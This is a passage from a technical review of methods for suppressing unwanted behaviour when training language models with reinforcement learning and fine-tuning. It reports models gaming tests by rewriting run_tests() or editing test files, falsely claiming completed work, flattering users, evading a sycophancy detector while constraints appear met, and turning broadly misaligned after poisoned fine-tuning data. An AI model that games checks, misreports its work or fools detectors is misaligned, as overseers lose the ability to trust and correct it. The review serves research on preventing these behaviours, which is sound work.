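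A small λ therefore penalises the behaviour strongly on prompts that the model always or never solves, and hardly at all on the rest. In the mixed group, training keeps reinforcing the flagged response unless λ exceeds two thirds. If the detector flags all four responses in a group, they all lose the same amount and the penalty vanishes, which is a problem when the model shows the behaviour every time.

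Normalisation has the same effect on false alarms. When every response solves the task and the detector wrongly flags one, that response gets an advantage of −1.73, and lowering λ does not change this. Graded scores are riskier still. If a judge model gives three harmless replies 0.10 and a fourth 0.12, this meaningless difference produces a full-sized advantage even at λ = 0.1. *StructReward* (2026) discards groups whose rewards have a standard deviation below 0.0001, but it would keep this group, whose standard deviation is about 0.0009.

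One remedy is to leave out the division by the standard deviation, as some recent projects do. Another is to normalise each reward separately before combining them. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) proposed the second in *GDPO* and compared both remedies with ordinary GRPO on a task in which small Qwen models learn to call software tools in a required format. Over five runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model produced the right format 76.3% of the time when trained with ordinary GRPO and 80.7% with GDPO. When trained without the division, it never learned the format, although its rate of correct calls was close to that with ordinary GRPO.

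In the four-response example, GDPO gives the flagged response −1.73λ in the first group and 1 − 1.73λ in the second, before a final rescaling across the whole batch, so the weight λ again affects the result in both groups. But normalising the rewards separately would still amplify the judge's 0.02 of noise. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) also objects that adding normalised rewards is still a hidden form of weighting, in which conflicting goals pull the same update in different directions.

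### Additive, thresholded and gated rewards

The penalty R − λd is *additive*, since any increase in *d* lowers the reward and enough extra task reward can always offset it. A *thresholded* reward subtracts a fixed amount when *d* passes a cut-off and nothing below it. A *gated* reward gives credit for one thing only if another condition holds, for example credit for the task only if *d* is below the cut-off. With λ = 1 and a cut-off of 0.5, four possible responses would receive the following rewards under each scheme.

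| Reward | Solved, d = 0.2 | Solved, d = 0.6 | Failed, d = 0 | Failed, d = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Thresholded | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Gated | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The additive reward still ranks a solution with a lot of the bad property above a clean failure. Thresholding reduces the effect of judge noise, because 0.10 and 0.12 count as the same score, but it gives the model no reason to go lower than 0.49. The gate removes the reward for a flagged solution but adds no penalty, so it is weaker against cheating than it looks. With *p* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, cheating earns 0.1 on average and honest work earns 0.9q, so cheating still earns more on problems that the model solves less than 11% of the time.

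Liu and colleagues tested a gate in the other direction, which rewards good behaviour only when the model completes the task. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on competition mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Staying within the limit is much easier than answering correctly, and in their training curves for a smaller model, the length reward neared its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness dropped. Lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the 7B model exceeded the limit. Cancellation within groups could explain this for GRPO, but GDPO was just as insensitive to the weight, which supports their explanation that the easier goal dominates until its weight is very small.

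They then paid the length reward only for correct answers. On AIME, a set of hard competition problems, the results were as follows.

| Training | Accuracy | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length reward always paid | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward always paid | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

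Gating raised accuracy but loosened control over length under both algorithms. Most developers would accept less control over length in exchange for higher accuracy. But for a behaviour such as deceiving the user, a gate that ignores the behaviour whenever the task fails would miss many of the cases that matter.

A reward that combines gates and penalties needs checking case by case. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer agents, gives a flat −0.5 to any run that hits the token limit before finishing. A finished run gets a judge's score, minus 0.6 if the model left out its reasoning. The designers wanted this penalty to stop models from skipping reasoning as a shortcut to looking safe. But a finished run with no reasoning and a judge's score below 0.1 earns less than a run that never finishes. This may never matter in practice, but ranking the possible outcomes by reward takes a few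 minutes and would reveal such cases.

### A penalty among many criteria

For open-ended tasks, developers often train on a *rubric*, a checklist of criteria that a judge model marks one by one. The reward is usually a weighted sum of the marks, and a behaviour penalty is one more item with a negative weight. A reply can therefore offset the penalty by meeting other criteria. If flattery subtracts 1 point and each of ten other criteria adds 1 point, a flattering reply can regain the lost point by meeting one more easy criterion.

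*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a controlled test of this on medical advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on rubrics, keeping the wording of the criteria fixed and changing only how the marks were converted into a reward. They tracked *coverage*, the score on the kind of criteria used in training, and *appropriateness*, the score on physician-written criteria kept out of training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in text.

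| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Groups rewritten, each with a failure clause | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by about five points but cut appropriateness by more than half. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. Changing the weights in the sum made no difference.

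Grouping helps because the reward for meeting an easy criterion then depends on meeting the others. Suppose a group has three criteria of weight 1: making the right decision about urgency, which the model does 10% of the time, naming a warning sign, which it does 90% of the time, and advising fluids. If the scores are summed, always advising fluids instead of never doing so adds 1 point. If the reward is 3 points only when all three criteria are met, and they are met independently, the same advice adds 3 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27 points on average. A failure clause goes further by naming a behaviour, such as delaying urgent care, that voids the whole group regardless of which criteria are met. Sycophancy could be another such behaviour.

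The evidence has limits. No version of the reward brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. A strict all-or-nothing rule did no better than partial credit for each group, so the useful change seems to be dropping the sum of separately marked criteria. On science questions, grouping the unchanged criteria or marking them overall recovered only about 3 points, while the rewritten groups recovered 7.5. A language model did the final scoring in place of clinicians. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that the trained model won under the rubric but lost when judges compared answers without one, and attributed this to failures the rubric omits. Both explanations can hold, because a summed score lets the model sacrifice some criteria for others and no rubric covers every failure.

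A perturbation test before training could have revealed the problem. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases, naming an extra item without discussing it raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered the reward by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

### Penalising overconfidence

For overconfidence, the right weight can be worked out exactly. The model gives an answer together with a confidence *u* between 0 and 1, and the behaviour score is the squared gap between *u* and the truth, known as the Brier score:

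$$R=\mathbb 1[\text{correct}]-\lambda\,(u-\mathbb 1[\text{correct}])^2,$$

where 𝟙[correct] is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With λ = 1 this is RLCR, a reward introduced by Damani and colleagues at MIT, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. If an answer has a chance *m* of being correct, the average penalty is smallest at *u* = *m*, so honesty about confidence pays. The average reward is then

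$$m-\lambda\,m(1-m).$$

At λ = 1 this equals *m²*, which grows with *m*, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. At λ = 2, an answer with a 30% chance of being right gets an average reward of −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero gets 0. Above λ = 1, the penalty therefore gives the model an incentive to give up on hard questions, and this incentive grows with λ.

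The logarithmic loss, another common measure of calibration, is worse in this respect because its penalties have no upper bound. If it is weighted equally with correctness, an answer needs roughly a 65% chance of being right before its expected reward exceeds that of a deliberately wrong answer.

Experiments support the extreme case. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares several rewards for Qwen 2.5 3B on a modified set of HotpotQA questions. Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

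| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 0.365 |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.005 |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 63.2% | 0.042 |

The model trained on the Brier score alone was almost perfectly calibrated but never right. The combined reward removed nearly nine tenths of the calibration error without lowering accuracy, which is about as good a result as a behaviour penalty can have. This result comes from one small model, and few properties have a score that honest behaviour provably minimises. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proves that another calibration reward, used alone, can make a correct response less likely when it is the only correct one in its group. Adding a separate reward for correctness counteracts this effect.

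### Sycophancy and admitting failure in GPT-5

OpenAI used both a behaviour score and a reward for honesty to train GPT-5, released in August 2025. To reduce sycophancy, it scored the model's responses in conversations representative of real use and used the score as a reward signal. OpenAI considers training more effective than changing the system prompt. On a fixed set of messages likely to provoke flattery, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, gpt-5-main (the fast model) 0.052 and gpt-5-thinking (the reasoning model) 0.040, where lower is better. In early live tests, sycophantic responses were less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

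OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o3, also sometimes claimed to have done things it had not done. OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. Some were coding jobs without the necessary network access or hardware, some relied on tools that OpenAI had disabled, and some asked about a missing image.

The formula for cheating shows that rewarding admissions of failure lowers the λ needed to deter it. Without this reward, an honest model earns nothing on an impossible task, and λ must exceed 1.25 with the detector described above. If admitting failure earns 0.5, undetected cheating earns only 0.5 more than honesty, and any λ above 0.63 is enough. The model may, however, admit failure too readily. If the 0.5 were available on every task, giving up would earn more on average than trying wherever the model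 solves less than half of its attempts. OpenAI limited this risk by building the obstacles itself, so it knew where an admission was justified.

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Deception in coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Deception when browsing tools are broken | 61% | 11% |
| Deception about missing images | 87% | 9% |
| Unanswerable questions on which the model abstains (higher is better) | 44% | 53% |

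Three of these tests closely resemble the training tasks, and they show by far the largest gains. Performance on unanswerable questions, which are less like the tasks OpenAI trained on, improved by only nine percentage points. This suggests that much of what the model learned was specific to the situations it was trained on, although the last test also measures something slightly different.

Neither set of results isolates the effect of the added reward. GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o and o3 in its data and in the rest of its training, and OpenAI reports no GPT-5 model trained without the sycophancy score or without the impossible tasks. It also doesn't give the value of λ, explain how it combined the score with other rewards, or report how the penalty affected task performance. It is unclear whether the grader used for the offline sycophancy results also supplied the training reward. If it did,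 the drop from 0.145 to 0.052 is not an independent check.

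## Setting a limit instead of choosing a weight

A developer can set a limit ε on the average behaviour score and let an algorithm find the λ that meets it, instead of choosing λ by trial.

The formal setting is the *constrained Markov decision process*, whose theory Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward. The constrained version adds one or more costs, each with a limit on its average. For a language model with one behaviour score, the problem is

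$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[d]\le\varepsilon.$$

The usual way to solve it starts from the *Lagrangian*,

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]-\lambda\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[d]-\varepsilon\right),\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

Training adjusts the policy to increase the average of R − λ(*d* − ε), while a separate rule adjusts λ to decrease it. If the average of *d* is above the limit ε, raising λ lowers the total without bound, so no policy can gain by breaking the limit. If the average is below the limit, the best λ is zero and the penalty disappears. For any given λ, λε is a constant, so the policy trains on R − λ*d* as before.

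### Finding λ by dual ascent

The standard rule for λ is *dual ascent*. In each round, the model writes a batch of responses and the detector scores them. The algorithm takes the average score, d̄, and sets

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\left(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\bar d-\varepsilon)\right),$$

where η is a step size. It then trains the policy on R − λd with the new λ and starts again. In the earlier example of a model that agrees with mistaken users, with β = 0.5, a limit of 10% and η = 1, the first rounds go as follows if training reaches the best policy for each λ.

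| Round | λ | Share agreeing | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 54% | +0.44 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 33% | +0.23 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 24% | +0.14 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 19% | +0.09 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 16% | +0.06 |

The weight λ rises slowly towards 1.17, where the share is 10% and λ stops changing. With η = 5, λ would jump to 2.19 in the second round and cut agreement to 1.4%, far below the limit. If no policy can meet the limit, λ keeps growing until the task reward has almost no effect, so a λ that never levels off is a reason to stop the run.

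A limit can produce results that a fixed weight cannot, as the three policies from the previous section show. Policy A scores 0.80 and shows the property in 30% of responses, B scores 0.76 with 10%, and C scores 0.60 with 2%. Under a limit of 20%, B is the best single policy, but a model that behaves like A half the time and like B the other half meets the limit exactly and scores 0.78. Under a limit of 5%, the best mix is 37.5% B and 62.5% C, which scores 0.66.

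A fixed weight produces the mix of A and B only at λ = 0.2, where A, B and every mix of them total 0.74. A alone is best just below that weight, and B alone is best just above it. The mix of B and C likewise requires λ = 2, where both policies total 0.56. Even at exactly λ = 0.2, the equal mix of A and B scores the same as A alone, although A alone breaks the limit.

Dual ascent gets the right proportions by alternating between A and B. With η = 0.6 and a limit of 0.20, λ rises from 0 in steps of 0.06 while the model follows A. At 0.24 the model switches to B, which lowers λ to 0.18 and returns the model to A, and the cycle repeats. The average over the rounds is 0.20, but the final model is either A or B. To get the mix, the developer would have to keep both and choose between them at random for each conversation. The KL penalty usually removes this problem because it makes the best policy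 change gradually with λ. That is why a single weight, 1.17, meets the 10% limit in the example above.

### Lag and oscillation

Real training changes the policy only a little in each round. Suppose the model needs five more rounds to switch after λ crosses 0.2. By then λ has reached 0.54. λ starts to fall only once the model follows B, and it reaches zero before the model switches back to A. The model ends up alternating between nine rounds at 30% and eleven at 10%.

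*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains this with control theory. Because λ is a running sum of past violations, it keeps rising while the behaviour is above the limit and peaks only when the behaviour returns to it. The paper adds two terms to λ, one proportional to the current violation and one that responds to how fast the cost is rising. In a simulated robot task with a cost limit of 200, the cost oscillated throughout training under the ordinary rule, and the extra terms damped the oscillation and greatly reduced the violations. A language model that breaks a limit during training does less damage than a physical robot would, but the developer may stop the run at a bad point in the cycle.

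*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) points out that a strict limit and a poor starting model make the running sum grow quickly. The paper replaces the sum with a weighted average of past violations. But this average shrinks to zero along with the violations, so λ can stay positive only if the model keeps exceeding the limit slightly.

### Averages, single episodes and worst cases

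A limit on the average severity treats very different models alike. Suppose the detector grades severity from 0 to 1. One model scores 0.02 on every response, and another scores 1 on 2% of responses and 0 on the rest. Both average 0.02, but only the second produces severe responses.

| What the limit applies to | Condition | Properties it suits |
|---|---|---|
| The average | average *d* at most ε | matters of degree, such as wordiness or mild flattery |
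| Each episode | total *d* at most *K* in every episode | acts where one is too many, such as deleting a test file |
| The worst cases | average *d* over the worst 1% of responses at most ε | rare, severe failures, such as encouraging a delusion |

Training alone can hardly guarantee a limit on every episode, because the policy chooses its actions partly at random. A developer can get close by setting *d* to 1 for any episode in which the event occurs and limiting the average of *d* to a small number. Dual ascent can handle this limit without changes. A strict guarantee needs a program outside the model that blocks the action or ends the episode. A limit on the worst cases needs a lot of data, since the worst 1% of a batch of 500 responses is only five.

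The limit also applies to an average over prompts, so a model can flatter users about health and still meet the limit by being blunt about geography. Separate limits for different kinds of prompt, each with its own λ, prevent this.

### Tuning effort in walking robots

The best evidence that limits save work comes from robotics. Engineers who train walking robots often combine ten or more reward terms and may spend months adjusting the weights. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, used three reward terms (for following speed commands, saving torque and moving smoothly) and 11 limits on quantities such as joint angles, foot slippage and contact between the body and the ground. They trained controllers for seven robots weighing 11 to 135 kg and retuned only one reward coefficient from robot to robot. They also adjusted some limits to each robot's size and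 shape, but those limits have physical meanings, such as a foot height in metres, and some come directly from the robot's specification file.

Kim and colleagues also worked through a small example in which a walking robot bumped its body too often, slipped and had the wrong gait. Fixing these problems with rewards alone took nine training runs. For body contact they tried weights of 1, 100 and 10,000, and for slippage 1, 100, 10,000 and then 1,000, because 10,000 had hurt the robot's speed. Using limits took three runs, one for each problem, because the first limit they tried worked each time. They chose both sequences themselves, so the nine-to-three ratio is only an illustration.

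A comparison between two robots is more convincing. When a 12-term reward tuned for one robot was applied unchanged to another that was twice as heavy, the heavier robot walked poorly. The version with limits carried over well. The original robot followed speed commands more closely with the 12-term reward, but the difference nearly vanished once both methods used the same formula for rewarding speed.

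These experiments support stating goals as limits more than they support dual ascent, because Kim and colleagues enforced their limits with a *barrier*. This is a term proportional to log(ε − average *d*), which falls steeply as the average approaches the limit. The barrier's steepness also has to be set, though one value worked for all seven robots. The simulator measured every constrained quantity directly, which no sycophancy detector can do.

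### Safe RLHF and its successors

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, did the early work on training language models with a limit. They asked crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. The cost is positive for responses the cost model classifies as harmful and negative for those it classifies as harmless. They first required a cost of at most zero for every response, but reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead.

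Their rule for λ is a variant of dual ascent that uses a moving average of recent costs to update the logarithm of λ. Updating the logarithm keeps λ positive. They also compute the advantages for reward and cost separately before combining them, so λ does not cancel out as it can under GRPO.

They trained Alpaca-7B for three rounds, collecting new labels each time and, from the second round, adding prompts written to provoke harmful answers. Crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of the original model's responses to the test prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human raters also found the final model more helpful. These gains come from the whole procedure, including the new data.

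A narrower experiment compared the adaptive λ with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100, using GPT-4 as the judge. The lowest and highest weights led to good results on one goal at the expense of the other, and weights of 1 and 2 also did worse than the adaptive λ. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the right λ has the same best policy, so the advantage may come from how λ changed during training or from a value that was not among the seven tested.

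The limits are hard to interpret. Dai and colleagues set the average cost at no more than 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. According to the cost model, a single response with a cost of −3 has about a 5% chance of being harmful. But a language model also averages −3 if 90% of its responses have a cost of −4 and 10% have a cost of +6, so the limit does not ensure that harmful responses are rare. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) counts a response as safe only if its own cost is at or below zero. One way to apply this rule in a limit is to replace every negative cost with zero before averaging, so that very harmless responses cannot offset harmful ones.

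By 2026 researchers had changed most parts of the method:

- *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) applies a limit in direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a reinforcement-learning loop.
- *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that handle images as well as text, with the same rule for λ.
- *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and adds one.
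- *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty.
- A 2026 method described by Chittepu and colleagues constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average.

The objection about guarantees matters in practice because a model can pass a small test by luck. If the detector flags 9% of 200 responses, the true flag rate could be above 12%, so the test does not establish that the model meets a 10% limit. The same 9% rate in a sample of 5,000 responses would establish this at the usual 95% confidence level.

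A fixed penalty can also enforce a limit if it applies only to the amount by which the average exceeds ε. In the three-policy example with a limit of 0.20, any weight above 0.2 on the excess makes the equal mix of A and B the best choice. The developer then needs only a large enough weight, which is easier to find than an exact one.

### A limit on increases in sycophancy

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira and colleagues derive a sycophancy penalty from a limit. Their condition is that, when a user is mistaken, the trained model may not agree more often than the reference model does. Among the policies that satisfy this, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to what ordinary RLHF would produce. They prove that there is exactly one, and that RLHF produces it if every agreeing response to prompt *x* loses

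$$\lambda(x)=\max\left(0,\ \beta\log\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{R/\beta}\mid\text{agrees}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{R/\beta}\mid\text{corrects}\right]}\right),$$

where the averages are over the reference model's own responses. If agreement always earns 1.0 and correction always earns 0.5, the formula gives λ = 0.5 for any β, as in the earlier example. But suppose that half of the agreeing responses earn 0.6 and half earn 1.4. Their average is still 1.0, but the necessary penalty rises to 0.65 at β = 0.5 and 0.83 at β = 0.1, because strong optimisation favours the best-paid agreeing responses.

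A separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also propose a single λ that enforces the condition on average across prompts. This loses much of the protection, because reward models favour agreement on some prompts and correction on others. If training reduces agreement enough on the prompts where the reward model favours correction, the average condition holds with no penalty, and the model can still become more sycophantic on the others.

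The condition also allows whatever sycophancy the reference model already has. In the open models that Yang and colleagues tested, most of the sycophancy predated preference training, so a ban on increases would have left it in place. A developer who wants less can set the limit below the starting level, which requires a larger λ. Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction in training. They point to an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy when the reward was used to choose the best of several responses.

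### A robot that hides dirt

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) studies a case where the behaviour score is exact. A simulated robot has 40 steps to clean a five-by-five grid with four dirty cells and a bin. It can carry dirt to the bin, one load at a time, or cover it with a rug. A sensor counts the cells that look clean, and the robot earns reward when the count rises, which happens when it covers dirt or picks it up. The true goal is to deliver dirt to the bin.

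The behaviour score *d* adds 1 for each rug and 1 if the robot is still carrying dirt at the end. Any dirt that disappears from the sensor's view has been delivered, covered or left in the robot, so in every episode

$$\text{rise in the sensor count}=\text{deliveries}+d.$$

The robot trained on the sensor alone reached a count of 23 out of 24 by covering two cells and delivering nothing. With the penalty, the robot also reached 23, but it covered no cells and made two of the four possible deliveries.

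The experiment tests a penalty because λ was fixed at 2 throughout, although Osei presents the method as constrained learning. Covering a cell earns 1 from the sensor but incurs a penalty of 2, which explains why the robot stopped doing it. The penalised robot also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from recorded demonstrations of genuine cleaning. In an earlier version, new data gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's true performance fell back towards that of the unpenalised robot. This suggests the penalty alone does not teach the robot to deliver dirt.

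The study covers only one layout, and some of its figures conflict. Osei describes the penalised robot as free of abandoned dirt but reports *d* = 1 for it. With no rugs, that can only mean the robot finished with a load. Discounting may be the cause, because with γ = 0.95 a penalty of 2 at the end of the episode weighs less than the 1 earned at pick-up if it comes more than 13 steps later. For the unpenalised robot, a count of 23 implies that it cleared three cells, but Osei's check of the equation uses two.

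The equation also shows that if a program kept *d* at or below *K* in every episode, the number of deliveries in each would be at least the rise in the sensor count minus *K*. For example, with *K* = 1 and a rise of 4, the robot must have made at least three deliveries. Osei proves this but did not test it in an experiment.

### When the detector can be fooled

No such equation links a sycophancy detector to sycophancy, so ε limits the detector's reading, not the behaviour. Suppose a detector with no false alarms catches 90% of sycophantic responses, and the developer limits flagged responses to 9% to hold the true rate at 10%. If training moves the model towards subtler flattery, of which the detector catches only 30%, the model can meet the same limit with a true rate of 30%.

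Dual ascent can make it harder to notice that the model is evading the detector. As the detector's reading drops below the limit, λ drops too, and the task reward recovers. The developer sees the limit met with little loss of task reward, as they would if the model had stopped flattering. A stricter ε does not help, because it raises λ, which is the reward the model gains by replacing flagged flattery with flattery the detector misses.

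## Using the score in training without rewarding it

A penalty or a limit rewards the model for a low behaviour score, and therefore also for fooling the detector. A developer can instead use the score to choose which samples the model learns from. The developer can also keep the bad samples but change the conditions in which the model trains on them, so that less of the behaviour carries over into ordinary use.

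### Dropping flagged responses

*Screening* takes place during reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of responses to each prompt, the detector scores them, and the algorithm discards the flagged ones before computing any averages. Suppose a group of four contains an honest solution, a cheat that passes the tests, and two failures. With a perfect detector, GRPO assigns these advantages:

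| Treatment | Honest solution | Cheat | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Screening | +1.41 | none | −0.71 |

The penalty pushes the model away from cheating, while screening only stops rewarding it. But false alarms do less harm under screening, because a wrongly flagged solution goes unused without the model being trained to avoid it.

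A benchmark from December 2025 compared the two on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would check the answer, but not that the model's code could replace this function. Before training, the model tried this in 0.09% of responses. After 200 training steps without a countermeasure, it cheated 79% of the time, and in another 14% it solved the problem but replaced the function anyway. A model trained with the loophole closed hardly ever cheated.

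With an exact detector, cheating fell to about 0% under the penalty and 0.9% under screening. Both versions solved more problems than the model trained without the loophole, though the reason is unclear. Under screening, cheating rose gradually during training. The detector flagged only responses that failed the real tests, so correct answers that also replaced the function stayed in the data and may have sustained the behaviour.

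Screening worked less well than the penalty when the detector was poor. A judge model caught about 85 to 95% of the cheating, but its overall accuracy during training was only about 50%. Using it for a penalty still suppressed cheating, but models learned to cheat in two of the three runs that used it for screening. Coding performance suffered in both cases. Across all detectors, four screening runs and one penalty run ended with more than 20% cheating. At equal detector accuracy, however, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than those trained with the penalty.

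Heavy screening is risky because the few cheats that get through have a large effect. Suppose ten of 16 responses cheat, six fail, and the detector removes nine of the cheats. The remaining cheat is the only rewarded response among the seven left, and its advantage is 2.45, compared with 0.77 for each cheat without screening.

The penalty failed for a different reason. It only cancelled the 3 points for passing the tests, so a cheat that was caught still earned 0.5 points for correct formatting, the same as an honest failure. A cheat that was missed earned 3.5. With a detector whose simulated accuracy was 90%, cheating therefore earned 0.8 points on average, and one of three runs learned to cheat. A penalty of 4 would have lowered that average to −0.1. With only three runs per condition, differences between neighbouring conditions may be due to chance.

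### Filtering examples before supervised training

Before reinforcement learning, many models go through supervised fine-tuning, which trains them to reproduce example responses, often written by a stronger model. *Data filtering* scores each of these examples once, deletes the flagged ones and trains the model on the rest.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a few bad examples can matter. In its task, a model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model receives the problem in one file and the test in another, and it can edit both. The training reward depends on whether the test passes, while a hidden check determines whether the model solved the original problem.

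Of about 16,000 solutions collected from OpenAI's o4-mini, the 15,599 that passed the test were kept for fine-tuning. This filtering is common practice, but it also keeps successful cheats, which made up about 1.2% of the kept examples. Without fine-tuning on these examples, two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning on them, several others did too, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended with a cheating rate above 96%. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, so the effect depends on the model.

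Khalifa and colleagues then tried several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One was inoculation prompting, which puts a request to cheat in the training prompts and leaves it out afterwards.

| Remedy | Cheating | Problems really solved |
|---|---|---|
| Strict instruction not to change the tests | below 20% | falls to zero |
| Milder instruction | below 20% | about 40% |
| Inoculation prompting | below 20% | drops early, recovers partly |
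| Penalty of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 | below 20% | recovers and keeps improving |
| Removing all cheats before fine-tuning | near zero | about 78%, the highest |

Even with the largest penalty, cheating earned 0.25 and an honest failure earned nothing, so it probably helped that the model could learn to solve most of these problems. Larger penalties worked better than smaller ones. Filtering required an exact check of every example, but only once, whereas the penalty needed a detector throughout training. In this task, a program that compares the files before and after is enough to detect cheating.

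The cheating also spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Khalifa and colleagues showed the models some of the tests and used a judge model to identify cheating among the solutions that passed them. The share of these solutions judged to be cheating rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 3% after fine-tuning to 17% after reinforcement learning. The models cheated by writing the expected answers into their code, so they had learned something more general than how to disable one test. Training with the penalty reduced the share for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode problems.

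If a filter misses some bad examples, the good examples mixed in with them can hide the damage they do. Fine-tuning on a narrow kind of misconduct can make a model misbehave much more broadly, which is called *emergent misalignment*. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions, but when a question about boredom was set on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. A developer whose filter is imperfect should therefore test the model on prompts that resemble the deleted examples.

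### Asking for the behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting keeps the bad examples and changes their prompts. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, describe the procedure for supervised fine-tuning:

1. Write several instructions that request the unwanted behaviour, such as code that works only on the given test.
2. Choose the instruction that most increases the behaviour in the untrained model.
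3. Insert it into every training prompt and train on the unchanged responses.
4. Leave it out when the model is in use.

The behaviour score helps with the second step and with checking the result, but no detector has to judge individual examples.

A simplified calculation suggests why this works. If the model chooses between two responses and gives the one in the training example a probability *p*, training on that example pushes the model toward that response with a strength proportional to 1 − *p*. Suppose the model would cheat 2% of the time under the plain prompt and 90% of the time under the inoculation prompt, which asks it to cheat. For a cheating example, 1 − *p* is then 0.98 under the plain prompt but only 0.10 under the inoculation prompt, so the example changes the weights much less.

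In four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues tested, instructions that elicited more of the behaviour also protected better against the model learning it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The calculation does not explain the fifth case, where the instructions reduced the cheating the model learned even though none of them made the untrained model cheat.

Small changes in an instruction's wording can greatly change its effect. Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2B on arithmetic exchanges in which the user is always right and the model praises them, which also taught it to accept wrong answers. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this sycophancy, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it far less effective. An instruction that asked for praise mostly reduced the praise and left the sycophancy in place.

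Inoculation has had mixed results in reinforcement learning. In the December benchmark, some inoculated runs rarely cheated after training and others cheated almost as much as they could. The most protective prompt also lowered coding performance the most. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has used inoculation in training its production models, where it substantially reduced emergent misalignment. Reducing emergent misalignment is a different aim from reducing cheating, since a model can go on cheating at code without becoming harmful elsewhere.

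The behaviour can also return when a prompt resembles the training instruction. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography. When asked its name in the format of those examples, the model claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly eliminated the claim in most runs. Restoring the instruction in the prompt raised the rate to close to 100%. In some runs, the claim also returned when the prompt told the model never to adopt unexpected characters.

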